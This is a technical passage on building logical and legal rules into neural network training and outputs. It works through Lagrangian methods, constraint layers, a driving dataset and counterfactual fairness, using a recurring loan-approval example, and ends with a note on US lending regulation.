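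In *Training Logical Neural Networks By Primal–Dual Methods For Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Lu, Khan and colleagues (2021) train such networks with multipliers on these limits and prove how fast the method approaches a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Chen, Sambidi and Noronha (2022) summarize a test on 435 congressional voting records in *Training LNNs by Prime-Dual Methods for NSR*, a set of slides on the paper. A simpler method, projected gradient descent, reached about the same loss but left logical inconsistencies. The primal-dual method came closest to meeting the limits when it could also learn the threshold, though it oscillated during training. Keeping the connectives intact helps people read the network as a set of rules, but it does not make the lender's decisions comply with any of them.

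Researchers have since applied multipliers to larger problems. *Position* (2025) argues for replacing fixed penalties with constraints throughout deep learning. It cites work on fairness across 100 subgroups and on safety thresholds for language models, and points to two software libraries, Cooper and TFCO, that handle the updates.

*ILCL* (2025) uses a multiplier to train an agent under rules in temporal logic. Whether the agent has followed such a rule may be clear only at the end of an episode, so the method converts the rule into a constraint on individual steps. It finds the rules by searching for a formula that accepts every expert demonstration and rejects other behavior. This would be risky for traffic law, because the formula would also have to permit any breach the experts committed.

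### When no multiplier selects the right model

The lenient, middle and strict models from the discussion of Pareto fronts show how the method can fail. They have 10, 32 and 40 disagreements with past decisions, and 50, 20 and 0 breaches, respectively. If a rule tolerates up to 25 breaches, the middle model is the most accurate lawful one, but the algorithm never selects it. When λ is below 0.6, the lenient model has the lowest Lagrangian, and its excess breaches raise the multiplier. When λ is above 0.6, the strict model has the lowest, and its unused allowance lowers the multiplier again. Training therefore alternates between a model that breaks the limit and one that is stricter than necessary.

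The Lagrangian's highest lower bound on a lawful model's disagreements is 25, reached at λ = 0.6, where disagreements + λ(breaches − 25) is the same for the lenient and the strict model. The best lawful model has 32 disagreements, and the difference of 7 is called the duality gap. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) warns that when strong duality fails, even the optimal multipliers do not guarantee that a model meets the constraints or is close to the best one that does.

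An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. If that penalty is 0.05 × excess² and λ is zero, the lenient model scores 10 + 0.05 × 25² = 41.25, the middle model 32 and the strict model 40, so the middle model now wins. *AL-CoLe* (2025) revisits this old technique for neural networks, where most earlier uses had little theory behind them. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies it to language models, with a separate constraint on each training example, and finds that the augmented version outperforms the ordinary Lagrangian.

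The gap may also be small without this correction if the network is flexible enough. A lender that tossed a coin to choose between the lenient and the strict model would expect 25 breaches and 25 disagreements, which matches the Lagrangian's value. Much of the theory relies on a similar argument that a flexible enough network can closely approximate blends of the functions it represents, so solving the problem with multipliers loses little.

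### What the theory guarantees

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, define what it means to learn under constraints from a limited sample. The engineer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, the model must be

- near-optimal: its average task loss on unseen cases is at most ε above that of the best model that meets the constraints;
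- near-feasible: its average rule loss on unseen cases is at most c + ε.

If an algorithm could solve the constrained problem exactly on the training data, the number of examples it would need is

N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures how flexible the class of models is and C is a constant. Halving the tolerance takes four times as much data. Ordinary learning without constraints has the same formula, so on this measure the constraints do not make learning harder.

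For neural networks trained with multipliers, Chamon and Ribeiro prove a weaker result, with an additional error in the task loss of

(1 + sum of the multipliers) × M × ν.

ν measures how closely the network can approximate the functions in a wider class, and M limits how steeply the losses can change. With a multiplier of about 7, this error is about eight times as large as it would be without the rule. The error affects accuracy but not feasibility, and more data does not reduce it.

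The result assumes that the losses are convex in the network's output, bounded and not too steep. Semantic loss becomes infinite when the probability of satisfying the rule reaches zero, so the software has to keep that probability above some minimum. There must also be a setting of the weights that keeps every capped loss strictly below its cap, which rules out a cap of zero. For the training algorithm, Chamon and Ribeiro also assume that each round of training gets close to the lowest possible value of the Lagrangian. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extends the theory to losses that are not convex.

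Engineers seldom train the network fully before each change of the multipliers, because that would take too long. In their experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro update the multipliers after each pass through the data. They acknowledge that their convergence guarantee no longer holds, although the results were good. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness for constraints on individual cases. Several networks may minimize the Lagrangian, and the paper's theorem shows only that at least one of them has the desired properties. Training may return a different one, so a lender would still have to test the finished model on new cases.

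### When a rare group carries all the breaches

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee may not show what a lawyer needs to know, because it only limits an average over cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the lender applies the cap of 0.105 to the average rule loss over all 1,000 applicants. The 950 verified applicants have a rule loss of zero. Without the rule, the model gives each of the other 50 an approval probability of 0.8 and therefore a loss of 1.61, but the average over all applicants is only 0.08. This is below the cap, so the model is correctly classed as feasible under the theorem, the multiplier stays at zero, and the lender approves every unverified applicant.

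The usual response is to average only over cases where the rule applies. Chamon and Ribeiro's framework allows this, since each constraint can have its own distribution. *Primal–Dual Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) similarly requires its classifier to detect a set share of the positive cases, however rare they are. Its multiplier changes by the difference between the achieved and required shares. For the lender, the average over unverified applicants starts at 1.61, far above the cap, and the multiplier rises to 7.

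This is much better, but the cap still does not limit the violation rate to 10%. The model could give seven of the 50 an approval probability just above 0.5 and the rest zero. The average rule loss would be about 0.097, within the cap, but the violation rate would be 14%. All seven might be customers of the same broker. The lender could add a constraint for that broker's customers, but it would have to know in advance which groups to check.

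Each constraint also needs its own data, because the formula for N applies to every distribution. If 5% of applicants are unverified, the lender must collect about 20 applications for every unverified applicant it needs. To estimate a finished model's violation rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires 738 unverified applicants, or nearly 15,000 applicants in total. If the lender tests the model on 50 new unverified applicants and finds no breach, the true rate could still be almost 6%. Training needs more data than testing, because the bound must hold for every model that training could have produced.

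A stricter alternative is a pointwise constraint, which limits each case instead of an average. But its guarantee allows exceptions for a share ε of cases. If ε is 5% of all applicants, the exceptions could be exactly the unverified ones. To keep exceptions below 1% of unverified applicants, the lender would need ε = 0.05% over all applicants. By the formula for N, that takes 400 times as much data as ε = 1%, whereas sampling unverified applicants separately takes only 20 times as much. So it makes sense to also restrict a pointwise constraint to the cases the rule covers.

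Boero and colleagues show how much harm rare cases can do. With pointwise constraints, each case has its own multiplier, equal to how strongly the solution depends on that case divided by how likely the case is to appear in the data. A large multiplier can therefore mark a case that matters a lot but that the training set may well have missed. In their example, x lies between 0 and 1, and the learner must choose the largest number θ that doesn't exceed any possible x. The correct answer is 0, the smallest possible x, but the learner can only use the smallest x it has seen. If x is spread evenly, that value shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. If values near 0 are extremely rare, it may shrink only like 1/log N. The smallest of 1,000 values would then be around 0.14 and the smallest of a million around 0.07, so a thousand times as much data would only halve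 the error.

Their remedy is to clip the multipliers at a maximum, which in effect lets the model exceed some limits for a fixed penalty. They tested this on predicting whether a team of AI agents would solve a programming task, using two collections of tasks, one with far fewer training examples. Compared with ordinary training, the clipped method raised accuracy by 10.0% on the smaller collection and lowered it by 0.7% on the larger one.

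That is a good trade-off when the constraint is an accuracy target. But for the loan rule, clipping the multiplier at 1 would leave unverified applicants with an approval probability of 0.40 instead of 0.10. Clipping relaxes the constraints with the largest multipliers, and a legal rule's multiplier is largest where past decisions broke the rule most often.

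## Building the rules into the model's output

Penalties and caps reduce breaches, but a network trained with them can still approve an unverified applicant. To prevent this, an engineer can add a final step that allows only permitted combinations of facts and decisions. This step may be a layer of the network, a correction to its output, or a logic program that derives the decision from the network's reading of the facts. Each guarantees that the output satisfies the formula, but some do so by changing the reading of the facts instead of the decision.

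### Deleting the forbidden combination

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of a classifier with one that calculates

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here x is the input, y is a combination of outputs, and q is the probability the network assigns to that combination. The factor c is 1 if the rule permits the combination and 0 if it forbids it. Z is the total probability of the permitted combinations, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1 again.

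For the applicant with a 0.8 probability of approval and a 0.6 probability of verification, Z is 0.68, the same total that semantic loss uses.

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| approve, verified | 0.48 | 0.706 |
| approve, not verified | 0.32 | 0 |
| refuse, verified | 0.12 | 0.176 |
| refuse, not verified | 0.08 | 0.118 |

The layer lowers the probability of approval from 0.8 to 0.706 and raises the probability that the applicant is verified from 0.6 to 0.88, although nobody has rechecked the passport. The output is formally lawful because the layer has raised the probability of verification, which makes an approval lawful.

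This can also change who gets a loan. Suppose the network gives another applicant a 0.8 probability of approval but only a 0.4 probability of being verified. The most probable combination is then "approve, not verified", which the rule forbids. After the layer deletes that combination, the most probable one left is "approve, verified", at 0.615. At the same approval probability, the layer approves every applicant whose probability of being verified is above 0.2.

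Semantic probabilistic layers accept any formula in propositional logic. Like semantic loss, they require compiling the formula into a circuit, and each prediction takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Gradients through the layers are exact during training. The layers can also learn correlations between outputs, which a network with independent outputs cannot represent.

### Holding the facts fixed

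A layer for a legal rule should take the facts as given and change only the decision. This is easy when the fact is a discrete input, because the formula in a semantic probabilistic layer can refer to discrete inputs as well as outputs. In one test, Ahmed and colleagues required a predicted path to use only connections that existed in the input graph. If the bank's records show that an applicant is unverified, the layer sets the probability of approval to zero, and if they show that the applicant is verified, the probability stays at 0.8.

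When a network has to read the fact, the engineer can apply the rule separately to each possible value. The first applicant is verified with probability 0.6, in which case the model approves with probability 0.8. The applicant is unverified with probability 0.4, and the model never approves in that case. The overall probability of approval is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of being verified stays at 0.6. The 0.32 probability previously assigned to the forbidden combination, "approve, not verified", moves entirely to "refuse, not verified".

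The table compares this with renormalization and with two simpler corrections. One raises "verified" to match "approve", and the other lowers "approve" to match "verified".

| Method | Approve, verified (network reads 0.6) | Approve, verified (network reads 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.40 |
| Renormalize | 0.71, 0.88 | 0.62, 0.77 |
| Raise "verified" | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |
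| Lower "approve" | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Hold the fact fixed | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.40 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, only the last method refuses both applicants. Even that method would approve someone with a 0.7 probability of being verified, since 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A 70% chance does not count as verification under identity law, so the lender should probably set a much higher cutoff for the probability of verification and have staff check everyone below it.

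Training through such a layer on the lender's history can make the usual loss infinite. This happens if the records fully determine who is verified, because the model then gives each of the 40 unlawful approvals a probability of zero. The lender has to remove or relabel those records before training, or else train the network without the layer and add it afterwards.

### Correcting to the nearest permitted output

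A correction can also start from the network's final yes-or-no answers and change as few of them as possible to satisfy the rules. For "approve, not verified", changing either answer satisfies the rule, so "refuse, not verified" and "approve, verified" are tied.

Weights can break the tie, but they may favor the wrong correction. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the annotated street videos, assigns a larger penalty to changing an answer when the network is confident of it and usually reliable about it. Suppose the network is equally reliable about both statements and gives the applicant a 0.4 probability of being verified. Then changing the decision carries a penalty of 0.8 and changing the fact a penalty of only 0.6, so the correction with the lowest penalty declares the applicant verified. The engineer can prevent this by entering the facts as conditions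 that the software may not change.

The method can handle any rule written in propositional logic. Finding the smallest correction is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but Giunchiglia and colleagues' solver took at most a few milliseconds per prediction. Training does not use the solver, so the method also works on a finished model whose weights the user cannot see.

For numerical outputs, the nearest permitted value often lies exactly on the limit. If a rule requires a following distance of 33 meters, a correction changes both 10 meters and 25 meters to 33. A small change in the network's proposal then has no effect on the output, so no gradient passes through the correction during training. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) avoids this by mapping forbidden values to points inside the permitted region, where the output still varies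 with the proposal.

### Layers that adjust one output at a time

Some layers need neither the circuit nor the solver. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) handles only rules of the form "A implies B", where A is a subclass of B. For example, an image of the stomach is also an image of the gastrointestinal system. The layer sets the output for B to the larger of the outputs for A and B, which adds almost no computation. This makes sense for subclasses, because evidence of a stomach is also evidence of the gastrointestinal system. But for the rule "approve implies verified", the same layer would raise "verified" to match an "approve" output of 0.8, even though a good credit record is no evidence that anyone has checked a passport.

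The network is trained through this layer, which requires a special loss. Suppose the network scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.1, and the correct answer is B without A. The layer raises B to 0.3, so the ordinary loss would push A up to raise B further. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's loss counts A's score toward B only when the label for A is true, so here it pushes A down and B up. With this loss, the network outperformed earlier methods on 20 standard datasets.

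*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends the method to rules with several conditions, some of them negated. The correction takes time proportional to the number of rules and only adds labels. The lender could therefore write "not verified implies refuse", and the layer would add the label "refuse", changing the decision instead of the fact. But every rule needs a label that the layer can add, which excludes rules such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green".

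A later version, CCN+, covers all of propositional logic. As Buleshnyi and colleagues explain, it goes through the outputs in a fixed order and adjusts each to fit the ones before it. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) applies the same idea to outputs with more than two values. The order determines which outputs change. For the applicant with a 0.4 probability of being verified, if "verified" comes first, it stays at "no" and the layer changes the decision to "refuse". If "approve" comes first, it stays at "yes" and the layer changes "verified" to "yes". In their tests of CCN+, Buleshnyi and colleagues put the outputs that appear in the most rules first, which is a reasonable default for artificial tasks, but for legal rules the engineer should put the facts first.

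Even when the facts come first, badly written rules can force the layer to change a fact. Before training, the software combines rules so that later outputs always have a permitted value. From "red → ¬enter" and "waved through → enter", it derives that a light cannot be red while an officer waves the driver through. If a camera detects both, the layer will change one of them. An engineer can catch this by checking for derived rules that mention only facts.

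CASPER's preparation time grows exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that the rules connect to a single output. The network can be trained through the CASPER layer, but part of the gradient is lost because, when CASPER has to turn an approval into a refusal, it sets both options to almost exactly 0.5, whatever the original approval score was. Konathala and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the distance between the network's output and the corrected one, which pushes an approval score of 0.8, for example, down toward 0.5.

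Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) offer layers of this kind as a software package called *PiShield*. The user supplies the number of outputs and a text file with one rule per line. If approval is output 0 and verification is output 1, the loan rule is "not y_0 or y_1". Rules can be propositional formulas or linear inequalities, such as a requirement that the maximum temperature be at least the minimum. Engineers can use the layer in training or attach it to a finished model. With the layer in training, the average score rose from 0.225 to 0.241 on predicting gene functions, from 0.288 to 0.303 on street videos, and from 0.430 to 0.458 on generating artificial data tables. The three tasks use different measures, so their gains can't be compared directly.

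### A branch for each way of complying

Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, build numerical rules into the way the network produces its output. To guarantee a following distance of at least 33 meters, the layer returns

33 + ln(1 + e^z),

where z is the network's raw output. The added term is always positive. A raw output of −2 gives 33.13 meters, and a change in z always changes the result, so training passes through.

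MultiplexNet handles a rule with alternatives by using one branch per alternative and a learned variable that chooses among them. During training, the loss is a weighted average over all branches. The method can handle any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over linear inequalities, but the engineer first has to rewrite the rules as one list of alternatives. Twenty rules with two alternatives each can produce over a million branches.

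Letting the network learn which branch of a rule to apply is a problem when the law makes that depend on facts. In Austria, for example, the minimum distance for overtaking cyclists is shorter in built-up areas. If the location is one of the network's outputs, the network can learn to select the built-up branch whenever the shorter distance fits the data better. The road's actual location should determine the branch. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) comes closer to handling such a rule because its constraints can depend on the input. Both in training and in use, it corrects the output to satisfy a mixture of logical and numerical conditions, provided they can all be met at once. In its experiments, accuracy eventually fell as the rules became stricter.

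### Leaving the decision to a solver

NeurASP, which Yang, Ishay and Lee introduced in 2020, leaves the final decision to a logic program written in answer set programming, whose rules can have exceptions. In "a driver may turn if stopped, unless a sign forbids it", the exception applies only if the program can establish that there is such a sign. This suits legal drafting well, but if the system misses a sign, it will permit a stopped driver to turn.

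For the loan, one network could estimate that the applicant is creditworthy with probability 0.8, and another that the applicant is verified with probability 0.6. The program contains the rule "approve if creditworthy and verified". NeurASP then works as follows:

1. It treats each combination of facts as a possible case and multiplies the networks' probabilities to get the probability of that case.
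2. A solver applies the rules to each case and finds every consistent set of conclusions, called an answer set. If a case has several answer sets, they share its probability equally.
3. The probability of a decision is the total probability of the answer sets that contain it.

Only the case "creditworthy and verified", with probability 0.48, leads to approval. The layer that holds the fact fixed gives the same result, because the rule works only from the facts to the decision.

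That holds for a single prediction, but training sends gradients back through the program. If the label is "approve", the loss is −ln(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.73, and its slope is −1.25 with respect to the probability of "creditworthy" and −1.67 with respect to that of "verified". Training therefore raises both probabilities, so every unlawful approval in the lender's history trains the passport network to accept similar passports. Blocking the gradient into the facts prevents this, as it does with semantic loss.

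Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. Konathala and colleagues note that NeurASP and the related system DeepProbLog have to count weighted combinations, a problem believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. In the CASPER experiments, DeepProbLog could add two handwritten digits, but with 16 digits it exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. Buleshnyi and colleagues found that building in the logic helped most when the rules were moderately restrictive and the network was small. With larger networks, the advantage over a network without the logic largely disappeared.

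The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes NESTER, which passes a neural network's outputs to a constraint program that enforces hard and soft rules over categories and numbers. The whole system is still trained end to end.

### ROAD-R

ROAD-R was the first public driving dataset with rules in propositional logic. It contains 22 videos of about eight minutes each, in which every road user and traffic light has a box with labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, dropped any that followed from the others, and kept only those that every label in the dataset satisfied. Of the 243 that remained, 214 make two labels mutually exclusive. All 243 rules together permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

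They then trained six versions of an object detector that differed in how they combined information across video frames. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule at every confidence cutoff they tried, and 99% did at the strictest. All six detectors sometimes labeled a traffic light both red and green. But these percentages may make the detectors look worse than they were. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules, because every box must have an agent and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. Most predictions broke about two rules, so many of them may have been boxes where no label reached the cutoff.

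The researchers tested a fuzzy-logic penalty during training, a correction of the output, and both together. The table shows the best detector's mean average precision, where a box must overlap the true one by at least half to count.

| Version | Score | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 30.78 | over 90% |
| Penalty in training | 31.78 | little changed |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 30.56 | none |
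| Correction weighted by reliability and confidence | 30.78 | none |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | none |

The penalty produced nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, and the correction produced all of the compliance. The correction that made the fewest changes lowered the scores of all six detectors, while the weighted correction lowered none of them. Each score is the best from several penalty weights or cutoffs, which probably favors the constrained versions slightly.

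Compliance with these rules has little to do with traffic law. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people break them, and they note that such rules would need a richer logic. Leaving them out was also right because correcting a detector's output to satisfy that rule could move a jaywalker to a crossing that isn't there, or delete the label "pedestrian". A rule about what people ought to do should constrain how the car drives, never how it describes the street. As Giunchiglia and colleagues recount in their later paper on requirements, in March 2018 a test car developed by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the street outside a designated crossing.

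Later work has used the same rules with other detectors. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) passes a detector's labels to a logical component, which starts from them when searching for a valid set of labels. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) applies fuzzy penalties to a larger dataset from the United States. The penalties made training about 2.75 times slower.

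### Results from newer layers

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on finding the path with the lowest total weight across maps from the game Warcraft II. The rules require a connected path from one corner to the opposite one. The table gives the percentage of paths that were valid and the percentage that also had the lowest total weight.

| Method | Valid, 12×12 map | Cheapest, 12×12 map | Valid, 30×30 map | Cheapest, 30×30 map |
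|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER in training only | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| CASPER at output only | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER in both | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

Semantic probabilistic layers and DeepProbLog timed out on both maps. A network trained with CASPER and then used without it produced about as many invalid paths on the small map as one that had never had the layer, so it had not learned the rules itself. A lender that trained with such a layer and later removed it to save time could lose all of the protection. On the large map, every path was valid but only 12% were optimal, so a model can follow every rule and still make mostly poor decisions.

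Buleshnyi and colleagues compared CCN+ with a solver that finds the nearest permitted output, using artificial tasks with 15 true-or-false outputs. With two rules per output, the uncorrected network broke the rules in 10.5% of cases. The solver raised accuracy by 3.9 points and CCN+ by 1.0. With four rules per output, the solver raised accuracy by 1.6 points, while CCN+ lowered it by the same amount. The solver's benefit shrank from 5.3 points with 80 training examples to 1.7 with 16,000.

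For numerical outputs, they tested the disjunctive refinement layer, which Stoian and Giunchiglia introduced in 2025. It covers the same logic as MultiplexNet but moves each number in turn to the nearest permitted value. With two rules per output, it increased the average error by about 38%, whereas the solver reduced it by 3%. The layer's preparation step timed out with more rules. All the labels in these tests obeyed the rules, so a correction had a good chance of moving a wrong answer closer to the label. On the lender's 40 unlawful approvals, however, every lawful correction moves the decision away from the label.

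## Equal-treatment law as a training constraint

Suppose the lender approves 42 of the 100 women who apply and 60 of the 100 men. If the law required an approval rate of at least 48% for women, the lender could comply by approving any six of the 58 women it refused. An inspector therefore can't tell from one refused woman's file whether her refusal was a breach. The violation rate is meaningless here because only the totals can breach the rule.

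Comparing group totals also requires many cases. With 100 applicants in each group, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53–0.93, so chance could account for much of the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to 0.64–0.77.

### Approval rates as constraints

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, and the usual measure is the difference between the rates, here 18 percentage points. The four-fifths test divides the lower rate by the higher one and checks whether the result is at least 0.8. US federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 hiring guidelines as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. The lender fails the test with a ratio of 42/60 = 0.70. It could pass by approving 48% of women, or by cutting the approval rate for men to 52.5%, although that cut would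 benefit no applicants.

Let w be the average approval probability the network gives to women and m the average it gives to men. The two constraints are then

demographic parity: |w − m| ≤ δ

four-fifths: 0.8m − w ≤ 0 and 0.8w − m ≤ 0,

where δ is the largest difference the engineer accepts. The excess over the limit can serve as a penalty, or a Lagrange multiplier can enforce the cap. If the average probabilities match the lender's rates, the four-fifths excess is 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06.

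The gradient of this penalty pushes every woman's approval probability up and every man's down, with the push on men 0.8 times as strong. If the penalty alone acted directly on the probabilities, approval rates would settle at about 46% for women and 57% for men. A lender that wanted to comply only by approving more women would have to stop the gradient from reaching the men's probabilities.

A network can also satisfy a constraint on average probabilities while the lender's decisions remain unequal. Suppose it gives every woman an approval probability of 0.48 and every man 0.60. The ratio is 0.8, so the penalty is zero, but at a cutoff of 0.5 the lender approves every man and no women. Refusing everyone also satisfies both constraints, so training has to rely on the labels to prevent that, as it does with the loan rule.

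### The same applicant with a different sex

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a test for individuals in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A model passes if each person would have received the same answer had their protected attribute been different. In symbols,

P(Ŷ = y | S = s, X = x) = P(Ŷ with S set to s′ = y | S = s, X = x),

where Ŷ is the model's answer, S the protected attribute and X the person's other features. Setting S to s′ means more than changing one field in the file, because sex may have influenced the other fields.

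For example, assume that income in thousands of dollars is

income = 40 + 5 × male + u,

where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and u stands for everything else about the person. A woman who earns 42 has u = 2. Her counterfactual keeps that u and changes her sex, which gives a man who earns 47. A lender that approves anyone earning at least 45 would refuse her and approve him, so it fails the test.

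As a training constraint, the rule is

for every person x with counterfactual x′: approve(x) ↔ approve(x′),

where ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. Unlike a group rule, it applies to one person at a time, but nobody has ever observed the second half of the pair.

### Earlier work with Logic Tensor Networks

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first used Logic Tensor Networks for fairness in 2021. To pursue demographic parity, they wrote formulas that require equal treatment of protected and unprotected groups. According to *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023), they first trained a network without these formulas, then used its outputs to judge which people were similar enough to compare. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) adds that a user could query the trained network, or examine how much each feature contributed to its predictions, and then retrain it with further constraints.

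According to *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025), the 2021 method reached demographic parity on three standard datasets and was at least as accurate as a leading neural method. Greco and colleagues (2023) found that success depended heavily on the choice of fuzzy operators, and that the best combination performed about as well as earlier methods without logic. The logic therefore probably helps more with stating and changing constraints than with making models fairer or more accurate.

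### Training on generated counterfactuals

Heilmann and colleagues extend LTNs to counterfactual fairness. First, a generative network called a causal normalizing flow produces a counterfactual for each person. A researcher has to supply the causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, and the flow learns the numerical relations from the data. A second network, D, then trains on three formulas:

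- for every person with a positive label: D(x)
- for every person with a negative label: ¬D(x)
- for every person and their counterfactual: D(x) ↔ D(x′)

The third can also apply separately to each subgroup, such as Black women, so that a large group cannot dominate the average. D trains on the labels alone for 1,500 epochs before the fairness formula is added. In the main results, all formulas have equal weight.

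If the fuzzy version of ↔ combines the paper's implication and "and" in the usual way, its truth value for predictions a and b is (1 − a + ab)(1 − b + ab). Two identical predictions of 0.5 score 0.56, while unequal predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 score 0.68. The formula therefore pushes the network toward equal predictions but also toward confident ones, whether or not they are right.

The experiments used three datasets:

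- Adult has 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The protected attribute is gender.
- COMPAS has 6,172 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict rearrest within two years. The protected attribute is race.
- Lawschool has law school applicants, for whom the network predicts a score. The protected attribute is gender.

Heilmann and colleagues measured unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for a person and for their counterfactual. If predictions are only 0 or 1, this is the share of people whose prediction changes. They compared the LTN with three other methods. The first trains an ordinary network on both the real people and the flow's counterfactuals. The second uses adversarial networks (GAN). The third, DCEVAE, uses an autoencoder that separates the features influenced by the protected attribute from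 the rest. In the table, lower is better for unfairness and the Lawschool error.

| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult unfairness | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS unfairness | Lawschool error | Lawschool unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTN, labels only | 0.782 | 0.160 | 0.671 | 0.156 | 0.767 | 0.096 |
| LTN, one fairness formula | 0.758 | 0.065 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.782 | 0.003 |
| LTN, subgroup formulas | 0.812 | 0.055 | 0.651 | 0.045 | 0.796 | 0.001 |
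| Ordinary network with added counterfactuals | 0.825 | 0.074 | 0.661 | 0.072 | 0.771 | 0.012 |
| GAN | 0.777 | 0.216 | 0.685 | 0.107 | 0.906 | 0.227 |
| DCEVAE | 0.831 | 0.109 | 0.665 | 0.188 | 0.754 | 0.210 |

The fairness formula cut unfairness by more than half on every dataset, with little apparent loss of accuracy. On Adult, however, the LTN with one fairness formula was only as accurate as a network that predicts everyone earns $50,000 or less, which is true of about 76% of the people in the dataset. Such a network would also have no unfairness. The subgroup version is a better result because it is both fairer and clearly more accurate than the LTN with one formula.

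The ordinary network with added counterfactuals is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same counterfactuals as the LTN but no logic. It was less fair than the LTN on all three datasets, but on Adult the gap was small and it was more accurate. GAN and DCEVAE were at a disadvantage because the test used the flow's counterfactuals instead of their own. Heilmann and colleagues also had trouble reproducing DCEVAE's published results.

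On the Adult dataset, the single fairness formula helped white men most and women only slightly, and it left women in the "other" racial category worse off. The subgroup formulas mostly corrected this, but unfairness in the worst subgroup was higher with them (0.084) than without them (0.066), although the 0.084 figure varied a lot between runs.

Doubling the weight of the labels in the single-formula version raised accuracy on the Adult dataset from 0.758 to 0.772 and unfairness from 0.065 to 0.078, which is the expected trade-off. In the subgroup version, the same change also raised unfairness but lowered accuracy from 0.812 to 0.769.

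Heilmann and colleagues then looked for other features that mattered more for one group than for another. For each person with a negative prediction, they changed one feature at a time to see which changes reversed it. In COMPAS, changing age reversed the prediction much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Adding a formula requiring that age not matter for Black defendants lowered unfairness from 0.047 to 0.032 and accuracy from 0.675 to 0.645. The imbalance in age shrank, but those in other features, especially the number of prior offenses, grew. On Adult, adding three such formulas in turn reduced average unfairness from 0.063 to 0.050 but raised it in the worst subgroup from 0.073 to 0.139.

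A trained LTN can also be queried about individuals, for example to find whether a similar person in the same subgroup received a different prediction. For a never-married white man of 23 with a negative prediction, the query returned a married man of 24 with a positive one. A constraint on gender does not address that difference, although US credit law also protects marital status.

### The assumed causal graph

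Whether a model is counterfactually fair depends on the causal graph. In the income example, the lender's single cutoff of 45 failed because the graph had an arrow from sex to income. If a researcher removes that arrow, the counterfactual of the woman who earns 42 is a man who earns 42. The lender refuses both, and the cutoff passes the test for everyone. Researchers often cannot tell from the data alone which graph is right, so they have to choose one based on their judgment about how society works.

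Even with the right causal graph, the generated counterfactuals must be accurate. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) proves a guarantee for its method that holds only if the network learns the distribution of counterfactuals well enough. A lender would struggle to check this condition because real counterfactuals are generally unobservable.

Heilmann and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of generator can greatly affect measured unfairness. When they trained and tested the LTN on the GAN's counterfactuals, its unfairness on Adult was 0.200, compared with 0.065 with the flow's. Changes in how they encoded the data may explain some of the difference. Still, a regulator who received only the lower figure would not know how much the result can vary. An LTN can show that the network treats people and their generated counterfactuals alike, but this may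 not be enough to show compliance, because the law protects actual applicants.

### US lending law in late 2026

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A constraint on approval rates addresses disparate impact.

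The federal regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognized disparate impact, as the "effects test", since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, now responsible for the regulation, removed the test in its final rule of April 22, 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for such a test. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favor or disfavor people on a protected ground.

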